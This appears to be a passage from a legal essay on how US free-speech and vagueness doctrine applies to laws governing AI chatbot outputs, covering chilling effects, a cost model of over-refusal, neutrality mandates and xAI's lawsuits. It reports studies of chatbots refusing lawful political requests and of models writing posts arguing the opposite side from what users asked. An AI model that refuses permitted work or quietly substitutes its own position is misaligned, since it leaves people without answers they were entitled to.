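xAI attacked HF 1606 for its breadth and its focus on content. AI Challenge Watch lists no vagueness claim, although the technical-skill exemption might have supported one. The rule against vague laws comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, and the Supreme Court gave the standard account of it in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). Richard Grayned had joined a demonstration outside an Illinois high school and was appealing his conviction under an ordinance against noise that disturbs a school. Justice Marshall explained that a vague law can trap people who had no fair chance to know what it forbade. It also lets police officers, judges and juries decide case by case what the law means, so they can enforce it against people they dislike. When the law touches speech, cautious people "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they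 need to.

Grayned lost on this point. The ordinance did not define how much noise was too much, but it covered only noise that disrupted classes in session at an adjacent school. Marshall thought this context gave people enough warning, writing that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language." A law about chatbots can likewise use ordinary words if the rest of the statute helps clarify their meaning.

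In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down parts of a federal law that made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors over the internet, or to display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. The law defined neither term and left unclear how the two related. Justice Stevens doubted that a speaker could safely assume a serious discussion of birth control or prison rape was lawful. The threat of prison made people more likely to stay silent. The Court relied on the First Amendment and treated the unclear wording as one reason the law would suppress so much lawful speech. It did not hold that the law was too vague under the due process guarantee.

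Courts tolerate more vagueness in rules for businesses, which can study a law in advance and ask regulators what it means. They also tolerate more when penalties are civil or when the government must prove that the defendant knew it was breaking the rule. The Supreme Court listed these considerations in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), but added that a law threatening free speech should face a stricter test. A civil law on chatbot replies gives courts reasons for both leniency and strictness, because it regulates a business and also a great deal of speech.

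### Why a model makes vagueness worse

A newspaper editor can ask a lawyer whether a vague law covers a particular article, but an AI company has to decide what the law means before it knows what anyone will ask. Its policy staff turn the statute into a guideline, reviewers use the guideline to label thousands of sample conversations, and engineers use those labels to train the model and set a filter's threshold. If the statute's central word is unclear, the reviewers will disagree. Suppose they disagree on 300 of 1,000 borderline conversations. The company still has to decide those 300, because the model will respond somehow to similar requests, and it will extend the company's choices to millions of conversations that no reviewer has seen. The risk of a penalty gives the company a reason to treat doubtful cases as forbidden.

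The scale of AI output also makes arbitrary enforcement easier. Within hours, a chatbot with millions of users will produce something that a hostile official could plausibly call illegal, whereas a newspaper may go years without doing so. The chatbot's company may also have a record of the output. An attorney general who wants to punish the company for other reasons, such as its owner's politics, can demand the logs and search them. A violation is almost certain to turn up unless the rule is clear enough to limit what counts as one.

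Vague wording is a bigger problem in a statute than in an AI company's own policies, even though companies already manage to train models on rules against "promoting" violence or "encouraging" self-harm. A company can decide what its own rule means and change its mind a month later, and nobody fines it for choosing the wrong meaning. With a statute, a court may settle the meaning years later and apply it to conversations that have already taken place.

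### Six requests about self-harm

A rule against output that "encourages self-harm" would leave a company much to decide. Adam's Law and the GUARD Act as first introduced use similar words. The following examples describe what a model might do with six requests.

Suppose a woman in despair asks a model to agree that her family would be better off without her. Agreeing would encourage self-harm by any definition, and legislators clearly want to prevent such replies. But the model might instead say that it understands why she feels this way. A crisis worker could say the same thing to keep her talking, and a plaintiff's lawyer could later describe it as approval.

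A novelist wants a scene in which a cult leader talks a follower into dying. The speech must be persuasive for the scene to work, but the leader is addressing another character, and the novelist isn't telling readers to do anything.

A counsellor who trains crisis-line volunteers asks a model for examples of the messages that strangers send to vulnerable people on pro-suicide forums, so that her volunteers can recognise them. Out of context, her training material would look much worse than the novelist's scene, and the model cannot check that she is a counsellor.

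A philosophy student asks an AI model for an essay making the strongest case for Seneca's view that a wise person may choose to die. The essay would defend suicide in general without urging any particular person to attempt it.

A man with terminal cancer in Oregon, where assisted dying is legal, wants help deciding whether to request it. A fair answer would include reasons in favour. Oregon's statute provides that a death under its terms is not suicide, but if another legislature restricted AI outputs about "self-harm", a company could not be sure that the term excluded such deaths.

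A student who cuts himself asks how to look after the wound. Good advice could prevent an infection and might lead him to talk to a doctor. Someone who reads the rule strictly could object that the advice treats the injury as normal and makes the next one easier.

The answers depend on whether the encouragement must be addressed to the user, whether it must be aimed at self-harm or need only make it more likely, and whether lawful assisted dying counts as self-harm. Each question has two possible answers, so the phrase could describe eight different laws. The narrowest would only require the model to avoid urging the despairing woman to hurt herself, while the broadest would make it safest to refuse all six people, including the two who most need a reply.

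A legislature could answer these questions in the text of the law by defining encouragement as urging a particular user to injure himself or herself, and by listing exceptions for fiction, education, medical care and lawful end-of-life decisions. The exception for fiction would be the hardest to write. Sewell Setzer was talking to a chatbot playing a character from a television series, so a blanket exemption for fiction would cover the companion chatbot conversations that led to these laws. A better exception might cover a story that the user is writing for others to read, but not a character that talks to the user about the user's own life, though some role-play would fall between the two.

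Courts probably would not strike the phrase down as vague in every application, because its core meaning is clear. They might instead read it narrowly, as the Supreme Court did in *United States v. Hansen* (2023) with a federal ban on encouraging or inducing noncitizens to live in the country illegally. Read literally, the ban might have covered a grandmother who told her undocumented family that she hoped they would stay. The majority gave "encourage" and "induce" their specialised criminal-law meaning, which limited the ban to intentionally soliciting or assisting particular unlawful acts, and so held that it was not overbroad.

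That solution is harder to use here because suicide is generally lawful, so there would be no crime for "soliciting" to refer to. State courts also decide what state statutes mean, and they may prefer to strike a word rather than narrow it. Minnesota's highest court did this in Melchert-Dinkel's case when it removed "encouraging" from the statute.

### Standards and checklists

An Arkansas law forbade social media platforms to adopt any feature or algorithm that might lead a user to suicide, drug purchases or an eating disorder, or leave that user "addicted" to the service. Federal judge Timothy Brooks blocked it in December 2025. According to MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules*, the trade association NetChoice had argued that the law was "hopelessly vague" because nobody can know in advance whether a feature will have such an effect on some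 unidentified user. The state replied that the law would apply only when a platform knew from its own research that a feature was harmful.

Only one of the two complaints in NetChoice's argument is about vagueness. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Williams* (2008) that a law is vague when it is unclear which fact must be proved, not merely when that fact is hard to prove. Whether a feature caused someone to buy drugs is a clear question, though it may be very hard to answer. But the word "addicted" is vague, because a platform would have to guess whether it meant a medical diagnosis, a feeling of compulsion or four hours a day of scrolling.

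Brooks reportedly based his decision on findings that the law was content-based and that it was both too broad and too narrow. He took the state's lawyers' statement that the law would stop an algorithm from "pushing certain types of content" as proof that it was content-based. A chatbot law with the same structure would be even harder to obey, because a company usually cannot tell which users an answer might harm. An accurate answer about the calories in a meal is harmless to nearly everyone who asks, but it might make one reader's eating disorder worse.

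California's AB 2013 is much easier to follow. It requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data and lists what the summary must contain. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes items such as the general sources of the data, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic material. xAI challenged this law too, claiming that it was vague and compelled the company to speak. On 4 March 2026, in *xAI v. Bonta*, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law because xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals".

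The list makes a vagueness claim hard to sustain. A developer may wonder how much detail a "high-level summary" needs, but it can check that it has addressed each item. A clearly drafted law can still face other constitutional objections, and Bernal was less confident about compelled speech. He thought xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" of that claim as the case developed, and the company's appeal was still pending in June.

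A checklist suits disclosure better than refusals. AB 2013 requires a company to disclose information about data it has already used, whereas a rule on outputs requires it to predict how its model will reply to unknown users. Adam's Law also contains a list, but several of its fourteen items depend on judgements of degree, such as whether praise is "excessive". If a chatbot tells a nine-year-old that her poem is wonderful, that could count as flattery or as ordinary kindness. California could reduce the uncertainty by publishing worked examples for companies to use in training before the duties begin in July 2027.

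## Why would a penalty for bad answers make a model refuse good ones?

A law that penalises only bad answers gives a company a reason to make its model refuse some good ones. If the model answers a doubtful request and a court later finds the answer unlawful, the company faces a penalty. If the model refuses and the request was harmless, the user goes without an answer, but the company usually loses very little. Lawyers use the term "chilling effect" for people or companies giving up lawful speech for fear of a penalty, and they worried about it long before chatbots existed.

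### Schauer's theory and its critics

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave the standard account in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). He did not object when a libel law deterred libel, but he was concerned that it also deterred lawful speech because people were uncertain what courts would do. As Penney explains in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), Schauer reasoned that even people who know their conduct is lawful must, if they are rational, allow for the chance that a court will disagree. A reporter may be sure that a mayor took bribes and still drop the story because her only witness might refuse to testify, or because she could not afford the lawyers even if she won. Justice Kagan listed similar fears in *Counterman*, in a passage that Freedom Forum's *Chilling Effect* quotes. Speakers may misjudge whether their words are a threat, the legal system may misjudge it,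 and the case will cost money either way.

Courts will always make some mistakes, so the people who write the rules have to decide which mistakes to risk. A stricter libel rule punishes more falsehoods but also scares more people out of telling the truth. Schauer thought free speech was valuable enough to justify leaning towards leniency, so he argued that the law should restrict less speech than is actually harmful, leaving what he called "a buffer zone of strategic protection" around lawful speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* gives the example of punishing only speakers who specifically intended the harm, even though careless speakers can do harm too. On this view, careless falsehoods have no value of their own, but the law tolerates them to avoid deterring true statements, even though this leaves some people who are hurt by falsehoods unprotected.

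Leslie Kendrick doubts that anyone can tell how wide the zone should be. In *Speech, Intent, and the Chilling Effect* (2013), she accepts that chilling is probably real and that judges should take it into account. But measuring it requires knowing what people would have said under a different law, which nobody can observe. Choosing a remedy also requires guessing how much of the lost speech it would restore. She concludes that the chilling effect alone is too weak a reason to choose one rule about speakers' intent over another. The claim that penalties chill speech therefore does little, on its own, to help a judge decide whether chatbot companies should be liable for careless failures or only for reckless ones.

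Penney raises a different objection, that people do not behave as Schauer assumed. Many psychology experiments suggest that people seldom weigh legal risks and benefits before they act, and most people do not know what the law says. For example, someone who shouts an insult in the street usually has not considered whether the statute on insults is vague.

A company is much closer to Schauer's rational speaker. *Chilling Effect*, an encyclopedia entry on the legal doctrine, says the real effects are among publishers, broadcasters and other institutions that regularly ask lawyers what the law allows. AI companies do this too, so the psychological experiments do little to undermine the theory in their case. Kendrick's objection still applies, because we can't work out how much a company actually refuses just from its motive to refuse too much.

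### The company's calculation

Suppose a request is harmful with probability *p*. If the model answers a harmful request, the company can expect to lose *F*, which includes penalties and legal fees. If the model refuses a harmless request, the company loses *c*, mostly by annoying customers. Assume the company loses nothing when the model correctly answers or refuses.

Answering then costs the company *pF* on average, and refusing costs it (1 − *p*)*c*. The company saves money by refusing whenever *pF* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. Rearranged, the rule is to refuse when

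*p* > *c* / (*c* + *F*).

Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the company ten cents and a harmful answer carries an expected penalty of $500 (both figures are invented). A $500,000 fine, the maximum under Minnesota's nudification law, would produce that expected penalty if the state caught and punished one violation in a thousand. Refusing would then cost the company less than answering whenever the chance of harm exceeded 0.10/500.10, or about 1 in 5,000. The company would refuse even a request it was 99.9% sure was harmless.

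Uncertainty about the law can also lead to refusals because, for the company, *p* includes the chance that a court will wrongly condemn a good answer. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 for a frank reply about assisted dying, the company has reason to refuse even when everyone on its staff thinks the reply is lawful. No filter can reliably distinguish a risk of 1 in 4,000 from one of 1 in 6,000, so a cautious company may block the whole subject.

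The threshold depends on who bears which losses. The figures in this table are also invented.

| Situation | Cost of a wrongful refusal | Expected cost of a harmful answer | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $0.10 | $500 | 1 in 5,001 |
| Rivals must refuse too | $0.02 | $500 | 1 in 25,001 |
| Company also bears the user's $20 loss | $20.10 | $500 | about 1 in 26 |
| Safe harbour that fails one time in 100 | $0.10 | $5 | 1 in 51 |

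The second row shows how voluntary and mandated refusals differ. A company that voluntarily refuses too much may lose customers to a rival. If the law makes the rival equally cautious, fewer customers leave, so each wrongful refusal costs the company less. A legal mandate can therefore lower *c* while raising *F*.

In the third row, the company takes account of what the refusal costs the user. The network administrator who loses an afternoon because a model won't write her exploit loses far more than ten cents, but her loss affects the company only if she cancels her subscription. Suppose the company refuses 1,000 requests that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. It prevents one harmful answer, which saves it $500, but costs the other 999 people $20 each, or nearly $20,000. The company will refuse these requests if it bears only its own losses, though it would answer them if it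 also bore its users' losses.

The penalty may still be justified. Without it, and with no damage to the company's reputation, *F* would be zero and the company would have no financial reason to refuse anything, however much its answers hurt other people. The penalty makes the company take account of those people, but it does nothing for users the model wrongly refuses. The imbalance is probably worst for free chatbots, whose makers earn little from each answer, and milder for an expensive tool that lawyers buy because it answers hard questions.

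A safe harbour reduces the penalty a company expects for a harmful answer. Suppose a statute excuses companies that take specified precautions, but courts find the precautions inadequate one time in 100. The expected cost of a harmful answer falls from $500 to $5, and the company can give answers with up to about a 2% chance of being harmful. Like Schauer's buffer zone, the safe harbour leaves some harmful answers unpunished so that companies will give more good ones. Its conditions then matter more than the size of the fine. If one condition is a filter that blocks every mention of suicide, companies will install it and refuse the widow who wants to know what to tell her children. A company that has met every condition also has less reason to look for dangers that the legislature overlooked.

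### Rare harms and accurate filters

When few requests are harmful, even a very good filter blocks mostly lawful ones. If users send a model a million requests and 100 are harmful, a filter that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly stops 1% of the rest will block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 lawful ones. The company could truthfully advertise the filter as 99% accurate, although about 99 of every 100 requests it blocks are lawful.

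The company would still want this filter. With the figures in the starting case, it avoids $49,500 in expected penalties and loses about $1,000 through wrongful refusals. But if each wrongly refused user loses $20, users lose about $200,000 in total. If $500 is a fair measure of the harm from a bad answer, the filter does roughly four times as much damage as it prevents. The filter would be well worth having, though, if even one of the 99 requests would have led to a death. Somebody therefore has to decide how bad the harm is before anyone can calculate whether a filter is worth having.

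The share of requests that are harmful matters just as much. If 10,000 of the million were harmful instead of 100, the same filter would block 9,900 harmful requests and 9,900 lawful ones. A rule aimed at apps made to undress people in photographs would therefore block far fewer lawful requests for each harmful one than the same rule applied to a general chatbot, even if both used the same filter.

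A second filter can also help. If the company used it to recheck everything the first had blocked, and the two had the same error rates but made their mistakes independently, only about 100 lawful requests would remain blocked, along with 98 harmful ones. Real filters are unlikely to be that independent. For example, both would probably block a counsellor's request for sample messages from pro-suicide forums, and for the same reason.

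### Measured refusals and their causes

Researchers have measured how often models refuse lawful requests, but it is harder to find out whether a law caused the refusals. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, tested six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*. They asked for the main arguments behind controversial claims, such as the claim that transgender women should not compete in women's tournaments, and for Facebook posts on both sides. They chose claims that might hurt people but are not incitement to hatred under international human rights law. The chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts and often argued one side but not the other.

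The two researchers pointed to company policy. All six companies had rules against hate speech and misinformation, but none said exactly which groups the hate-speech rules protected. This explanation is plausible, but the test could not link particular refusals to particular rules, and the researchers accepted that other policies may have contributed. The prompts were also deliberately provocative, so the 40% refusal rate should not be applied to ordinary users' requests.

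The think tank's later tests strengthen the case that companies were responsible. In *That Violates My Policies*, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) sent 64 lawful but controversial prompts to each of eight models. Outright refusals had become rare. Grok 4 earned a perfect score, and the newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were more open than those companies' earlier ones. The prompts in the first test were already lawful in the United States, so a change in what American law allowed is unlikely to explain the improvement. The exception was Alibaba's Qwen3, which systematically refused, and Chinese state censorship is the likely explanation.

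A low refusal rate can hide other restrictions. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton, in their chapter of the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, used software to turn news headlines into questions of opinion. They then asked models to answer each question both ways and to write social media posts for each side. No model refused. But when asked for posts answering "no", GPT and DeepSeek each wrote one answering "yes" 22% of the time. When asked for posts answering "yes", GPT wrote one answering "no" 11% of the time and DeepSeek 13%. A count of refusals would include these posts as successes, even though they argue the opposite of what the user requested.

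Greene and Shapiro attribute these switches mainly to companies' design choices, reasoning that large commercial models probably learn from similar data. This reasoning is weak because no company in the report disclosed its training data. Another AI model, GPT-4o, classified which side each post took, so some of the apparent switches may be its errors.

The most recent of these studies, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), is also the most relevant to law. The Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews Meta's content decisions, published it in July. The Board asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. It used ratings from the American organisation Freedom House to separate countries that permit political criticism from those that restrict it. On average, the models refused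 14% of requests about the permissive countries and 34% of requests about the restrictive ones.

The pattern of refusals follows national censorship laws, but those laws are very unlikely to have required the refusals. The Oversight Board sent its requests from Australia to services hosted mostly in the United States. When Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, its response cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which has no force in either place. The explanation given in a refusal is also not good evidence of its cause. Some models' refusals cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, but the same models wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles.

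Several explanations would fit. A company might apply one cautious rule everywhere to protect its business in restrictive countries. A model might have learned from text that censors had already shaped, or it might have generalised from its training to keep users safe, since a protester with such a flyer could go to prison. The Board says it cannot tell which explanation is right, and it used only a small number of prompts. The 14% also suggests that models refuse a good deal of political criticism even where the law freely allows it, so blaming the law for every refusal would greatly exaggerate the law's effect.

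Some computer scientists test for over-refusal with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. These benchmarks help identify models that react to alarming words instead of meaning. They are less useful for judging a law, because their designers pick requests likely to fool a model, and the score does not show why the company made its filter as strict as it did.

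To isolate a law's effect, researchers would need to send identical requests to the same product from both sides of a state border, or before and after a penalty took effect. They could have done this with Grok between 1 August and 2 October 2026, when Minnesota's nudification law applied to xAI, by uploading the same harmless photographs from Minnesota and from Wisconsin. xAI's statement that it would suspend features for Minnesotans is still better evidence of a chilling effect than any of the refusal rates, because the company linked the change to the fines. But xAI made the statement while it was suing the state, and the statement gives no count of the lawful pictures people could no longer make.

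### Monitoring and age checks

A company has to examine what users write to refuse dangerous requests or refer a suicidal user to a crisis line. Software does most of this, but a company that wants fewer mistakes may have staff read the conversations its filter has stopped. In the example above, staff would read 10,098 requests to find 99 harmful ones, and would see questions that the other 9,999 people may never have asked even a friend.

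People who expect this may not ask at all. Penney collects studies of how people behaved after they learned of government surveillance. In a 2013 survey for the writers' association PEN, 28% of the American writers who answered said they had curtailed or avoided certain online activities because they feared surveillance. Other researchers found effects on the use of Wikipedia and Google after Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's programmes. Records of searches and page views are better evidence than surveys because they show what people did. Monitoring can also deter wrongdoing. In a 2019 experiment, online surveillance reduced people's intentions to break the law.

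Most of this research concerned governments, and people may fear a chatbot company less than a security agency. But Penney's theory predicts stronger effects when a threat is personal, and a message telling a user that her last question triggered a safety check is much more personal than a news story about spies. If she stops asking, measurements of refusals will miss the loss, because they include only questions that users ask.

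Age checks deter some adults too, including those who have no identity document or do not want to link one to their questions about an illness. A law can reduce the privacy risk by limiting what companies keep, as Tennessee does by barring social media companies from keeping the identifying information they use to verify ages. But users still have to hand over that information and trust the company to obey the law.

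### The price of obeying a law that may be invalid

Tennessee's law also produced the most relevant recent ruling on these costs, although it covers social media and not AI. It requires companies to verify the age of everyone who opens an account, get a parent's consent before a minor joins, and give parents tools to supervise the minor's account. A court can impose up to $1,000 for each violation. The trade association NetChoice sued in October 2024 and asked for a preliminary injunction. The trial judge refused in June 2025 because he did not think the companies would suffer irreparable harm during the case, meaning harm that a final judgment could not undo.

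The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati, disagreed by two votes to one on 28 August 2026. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Skrmetti* (2026), Judge Alice Batchelder wrote that the companies faced a "Hobson's choice" between spending money to obey a law that might be unconstitutional and disobeying it at the risk of severe penalties. NetChoice said its members could never recover the money, because Tennessee is immune from suits for damages. Batchelder therefore counted even a common, small expense as irreparable harm, but added that a small one should carry little weight. Appeals courts in New York, Philadelphia and Chicago have taken the opposite view of compliance costs.

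Batchelder also took chilled speech into account, quoting the Supreme Court's remark earlier that year that the value of the sword of Damocles is "that it hangs—not that it drops". She thought it was enough that Tennessee's attorney general had said NetChoice's members were breaking the law and had refused to promise that he would wait, even though he had not prosecuted anyone.

Two small members of NetChoice said they would shut out minors rather than pay to comply with the law. Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, estimated that checking identities would cost far more than it earns from each user. Dreamwidth, a blogging site, said it could not afford the extra staff and would restrict new accounts. Judge Eric Clay, dissenting, thought this contradicted their complaint about costs, since a site without young users needs no system for parental consent. But the sites avoided the expense by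 giving up those users. A chatbot company makes a similar choice when it refuses a question because answering would earn it ten cents and careful checking would cost more.

Clay had a stronger point about timing. The attorney general had promised ten days' notice before suing any of the members, so they could have asked for an injunction then. Batchelder answered that the attorney general did not have to accept anything the members said in those ten days, and that a court could still fine them for past violations even if they offered to comply at once.

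The ruling does not decide whether Tennessee's law violates the First Amendment. The trial judge must now consider that question and weigh it against the public interest, and he may limit any injunction to the companies that proved their costs. A law can impose costs and still be valid. In June 2026 the same appeals court upheld Ohio's parental consent requirement. Clay called the requirement a "marginal burden" in the lead opinion, as quoted in CBS News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored*, and Batchelder agreed with the result. The Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. David Anthony Yost* (2026) order of 17 August then put the Ohio decision on hold so that NetChoice could ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

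An AI company that challenges a law on outputs can now cite *Skrmetti*, but it cannot be sure that other judges will agree. *Chill* (Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky, 2026) points out that the Supreme Court has never set a test for when chilled speech is enough to bring a case or to win one. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court rejected a challenge by lawyers and journalists who had stopped making confidential calls for fear of surveillance, because they could not show that the government was likely to intercept their calls. In other cases it has struck down laws largely because they might chill speech. *Chill* argues that courts should strike down a chilling law as a whole unless the government can justify it or show that narrower relief would be enough. That would help a company facing a statute like Adam's Law, which it would otherwise have to challenge one provision at a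 time. It would also make rulings depend heavily on the predictions about behaviour that Kendrick considers unreliable.

### Small developers, open weights and switching

Some compliance costs are about the same however many users a company has. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the risk assessment and audit for a companion chatbot cost $200,000 a year. A company with 100 million users would pay a fifth of a cent per user, while one with 10,000 users would pay $20. The small company might leave the state or drop the feature the law covers. Its users would then lose every answer, including those that no legislator wanted to stop. An exemption for small companies would prevent this, but a small app can harm a child as much as a large one can.

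Developers who publish a model's weights cannot monitor conversations on other people's computers, adjust a filter when problems appear or check users' ages. If the law holds them responsible for what the model later writes, they can remove material from the training data, as Moonshot did, or keep the weights private. Training the model to refuse gives them limited protection, because someone with the weights can retrain it to comply. A law that places its duties on whoever offers the chatbot to the public, as California's SB 243 does, avoids most of these problems, but it does not cover a person who runs the model alone at home.

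A person who gets around a filter by switching to a downloaded model may be the one the legislature most wanted to stop. Suppose the filter blocks 99 harmful requests and 9,999 lawful ones, but 60 of the people making the harmful requests get their answers from a downloaded model instead. The filter then prevents only 39 harmful answers, and it blocks about 256 lawful requests for each one, up from 101. Lawful users can switch too, which reduces their loss, but someone with a passing question about a rash has less reason to install new software than a thief who expects to make money.

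The number of people who switch to another model will vary with the harm. A professional hacker blocked by one company can download a capable open model the same day. A fifteen-year-old in despair is less likely to switch, and a delay of a few hours may be enough to protect her. But if she does move to an unregulated chatbot, she loses the crisis referral that the regulated one had to give her.

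## May a government require a model to be neutral, or punish a company for its refusals?

Officials also object when models refuse too much or seem to take sides. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, threatened to investigate OpenAI because ChatGPT had ranked Donald Trump lowest among recent presidents on antisemitism, but he never sued. FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* recounts that Bailey called the answer "objectively" wrong, cited Trump's decision to move the American embassy to Jerusalem, and treated the ranking as possibly deceiving consumers.

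A law could require chatbots to give balanced answers, or forbid them to refuse political questions. Such a law would make a company produce words it did not choose, which American lawyers call compelled speech. Courts generally treat compelled speech with the same suspicion as censorship.

### A newspaper's right not to print a reply

In 1972 Pat Tornillo, who led a teachers' union, ran for the Florida legislature, and the *Miami Herald* published two editorials against him. Florida law entitled a candidate attacked by a newspaper to a free reply, printed as prominently as the attack. The *Herald* refused to print Tornillo's replies, and in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the paper. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that a reply uses space and money the paper could spend on something else, so an editor may find it safer not to write about the candidate.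 He added that even if replies cost nothing, choosing what goes into a newspaper is a job for its editors, not the state.

Burger's point about caution applies to chatbots, even though companies can generate extra text at almost no cost. If a company risks a fine whenever its model gives an unbalanced answer about abortion, it can protect itself by having the model refuse every question on the subject. A neutrality law could therefore produce more refusals. The legislature could ban those refusals too, but then the company would have to provide answers about abortion that an official would review for balance.

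His point about editors helps an AI company only if the company is like an editor, as *Moody* suggests social media companies are when they compile feeds. If Salib, or Austin and Levy, are right that nobody at the company is speaking, a neutrality law does not compel anyone's speech. Users could still object as listeners, because a law requiring every chatbot to be neutral would prevent them from getting one that argues from Catholic teaching or a socialist point of view.

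### Who decides what is balanced?

Under Florida's right-of-reply law, officials only had to decide whether a newspaper had attacked a candidate, and the candidate wrote the reply. A law requiring balanced outputs would give officials much more to judge. Suppose that 80% of economists oppose rent control and 60% of voters support it (both figures are invented), and a user asks a chatbot whether her city should adopt it. Opponents would get half the answer if balance means equal space, 80% if it means following expert opinion, and 40% if it means following public opinion. Officials would have to choose one of these standards. They would also have to decide which views deserve any space, because an answer that gave half its length to the claim that vaccines cause autism would mislead the user.

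Officials could avoid some of these judgements by testing for consistency. They might ask a model for a poem praising Donald Trump and another praising Joe Biden, and require it to treat the two requests alike, without deciding whether either man deserves a poem. But someone has to choose the pairs, and most people would want a company to take a side in some of them, for example by letting its model praise Churchill but not Stalin.

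From 1949 the Federal Communications Commission's "fairness doctrine" required radio and television stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1969 because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one. The commission abandoned it in 1987, after concluding that it made stations avoid controversy. A former official in the Kennedy administration admitted that Democrats had used fairness complaints to harass right-wing stations. The number of chatbots is not limited by a shortage of frequencies, so a state defending a neutrality law for them would need a different justification.

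### A few companies with a great deal of influence

The best available justification for requiring neutrality is that a handful of companies make the chatbots most people use. A slant that matters little in one newspaper could matter a great deal in a chatbot, which talks privately with millions of people, so rivals can't see what it says and respond. Readers usually know which way a newspaper leans, but they may take a chatbot for a neutral reference work. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 million voters ask the same chatbot about an election and its slant changes one vote in 200. That would change 50,000 votes. Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin in 2020 by about 43,000 votes in total, although the 50,000 would be spread across the whole country.

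In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) argues that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has moved from protecting the free circulation of information towards protecting editors' control, and that courts now need a theory that can deal with concentrated power over communication. Mei does not claim that existing law contains such a theory, and expects courts to strike down most state rules on how platforms moderate content.

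Tornillo's lawyers also made the argument about concentration. Burger described at length how a few owners had come to control American newspapers, but he still ruled for the *Herald*. The Court was more receptive in the 1990s, when it let Congress require cable companies to carry local television stations, partly because a cable company controls nearly everything that reaches a subscriber's set. That rule applied regardless of what the stations broadcast, so it is a better precedent for making a dominant phone company offer rival chatbots than for dictating what any chatbot writes.

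A neutrality law would also concentrate power further, because a single regulator could influence every company's model, and whoever won the next election would gain control of that regulator. Supporters can fairly answer that voters can remove officials but not chief executives. Yet officials have a direct interest in how chatbots describe them, as the Missouri letter illustrates. A legislature worried about hidden slant could instead require companies to publish the instructions they give their models, or use competition law to keep alternatives available. Companies might object to compelled disclosure too, but disclosure would not require anyone to decide what a fair answer is.

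### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado's dispute with xAI began with SB24-205, a law enacted in May 2024 that did not mention political balance. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), the law applied to "high-risk" systems, those that make or substantially influence important decisions in areas such as hiring, housing, lending and education. Developers of these systems and businesses that used them had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included discriminatory effects as well as intentional discrimination. Developers also had to disclose how they had trained a system and its risks of discrimination. Businesses using a system had to assess its impact and tell consumers when it helped make a decision about them.

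For example, a lender's model might have no data on applicants' race and still approve 60% of white applicants and 45% of black applicants because it relies on postcodes. Such a gap is not always unlawful, but SB24-205 would have required the developer and the lender to take reasonable care over the risk of discrimination.

xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. It claimed that the law compelled speech, discriminated by content and viewpoint, burdened users' speech, regulated business outside Colorado, denied equal protection and was vague. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports the company's argument that developing a model is an "expressive act", and that the law would force it to change its training data and system prompts to suit the state. In a passage quoted by Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act*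 (2026), xAI called the law an attempt to build "the State's preferred views" into AI systems. It could point to an exemption for systems whose only purpose is to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

xAI's speech claim looks weak for a loan score. Refusing a loan is an act, and the state can forbid discriminatory acts even when a business carries them out in words, such as a sign that turns away applicants of one race. The claim is stronger for a general model like xAI's Grok. If a bank used Grok to assess applicants, xAI might have to retrain the same model that writes other users' essays on affirmative action, and the retraining could change those essays. Colorado could answer that xAI was free to build a separate version for lenders or to forbid such uses in its terms. The vagueness claim faces the difficulty that courts have long applied "reasonable care" in accident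 cases, although they have had little practice in applying it to statistical models.

On 24 April the federal government asked to join the suit, its first intervention against a state AI law according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It did not adopt the free-speech claims. In a press release, the Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, both by making companies prevent unintentional disparities and by exempting some discrimination that promotes diversity. A court could resolve the second objection by striking out the exemption, but accepting the first would threaten much older laws, because federal employment law has also restricted unjustified disparities since the 1970s.

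The same afternoon, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to pause enforcement. Cole, in *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*, stresses that Weiser did so voluntarily and that the judge approved the agreement within hours. No court had found anything wrong with the law. Cole describes a general halt to enforcement, but Cooper and colleagues describe a narrower promise not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had decided xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI would file after Weiser wrote detailed rules. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* therefore told employers to keep preparing for the law's 30 June start date.

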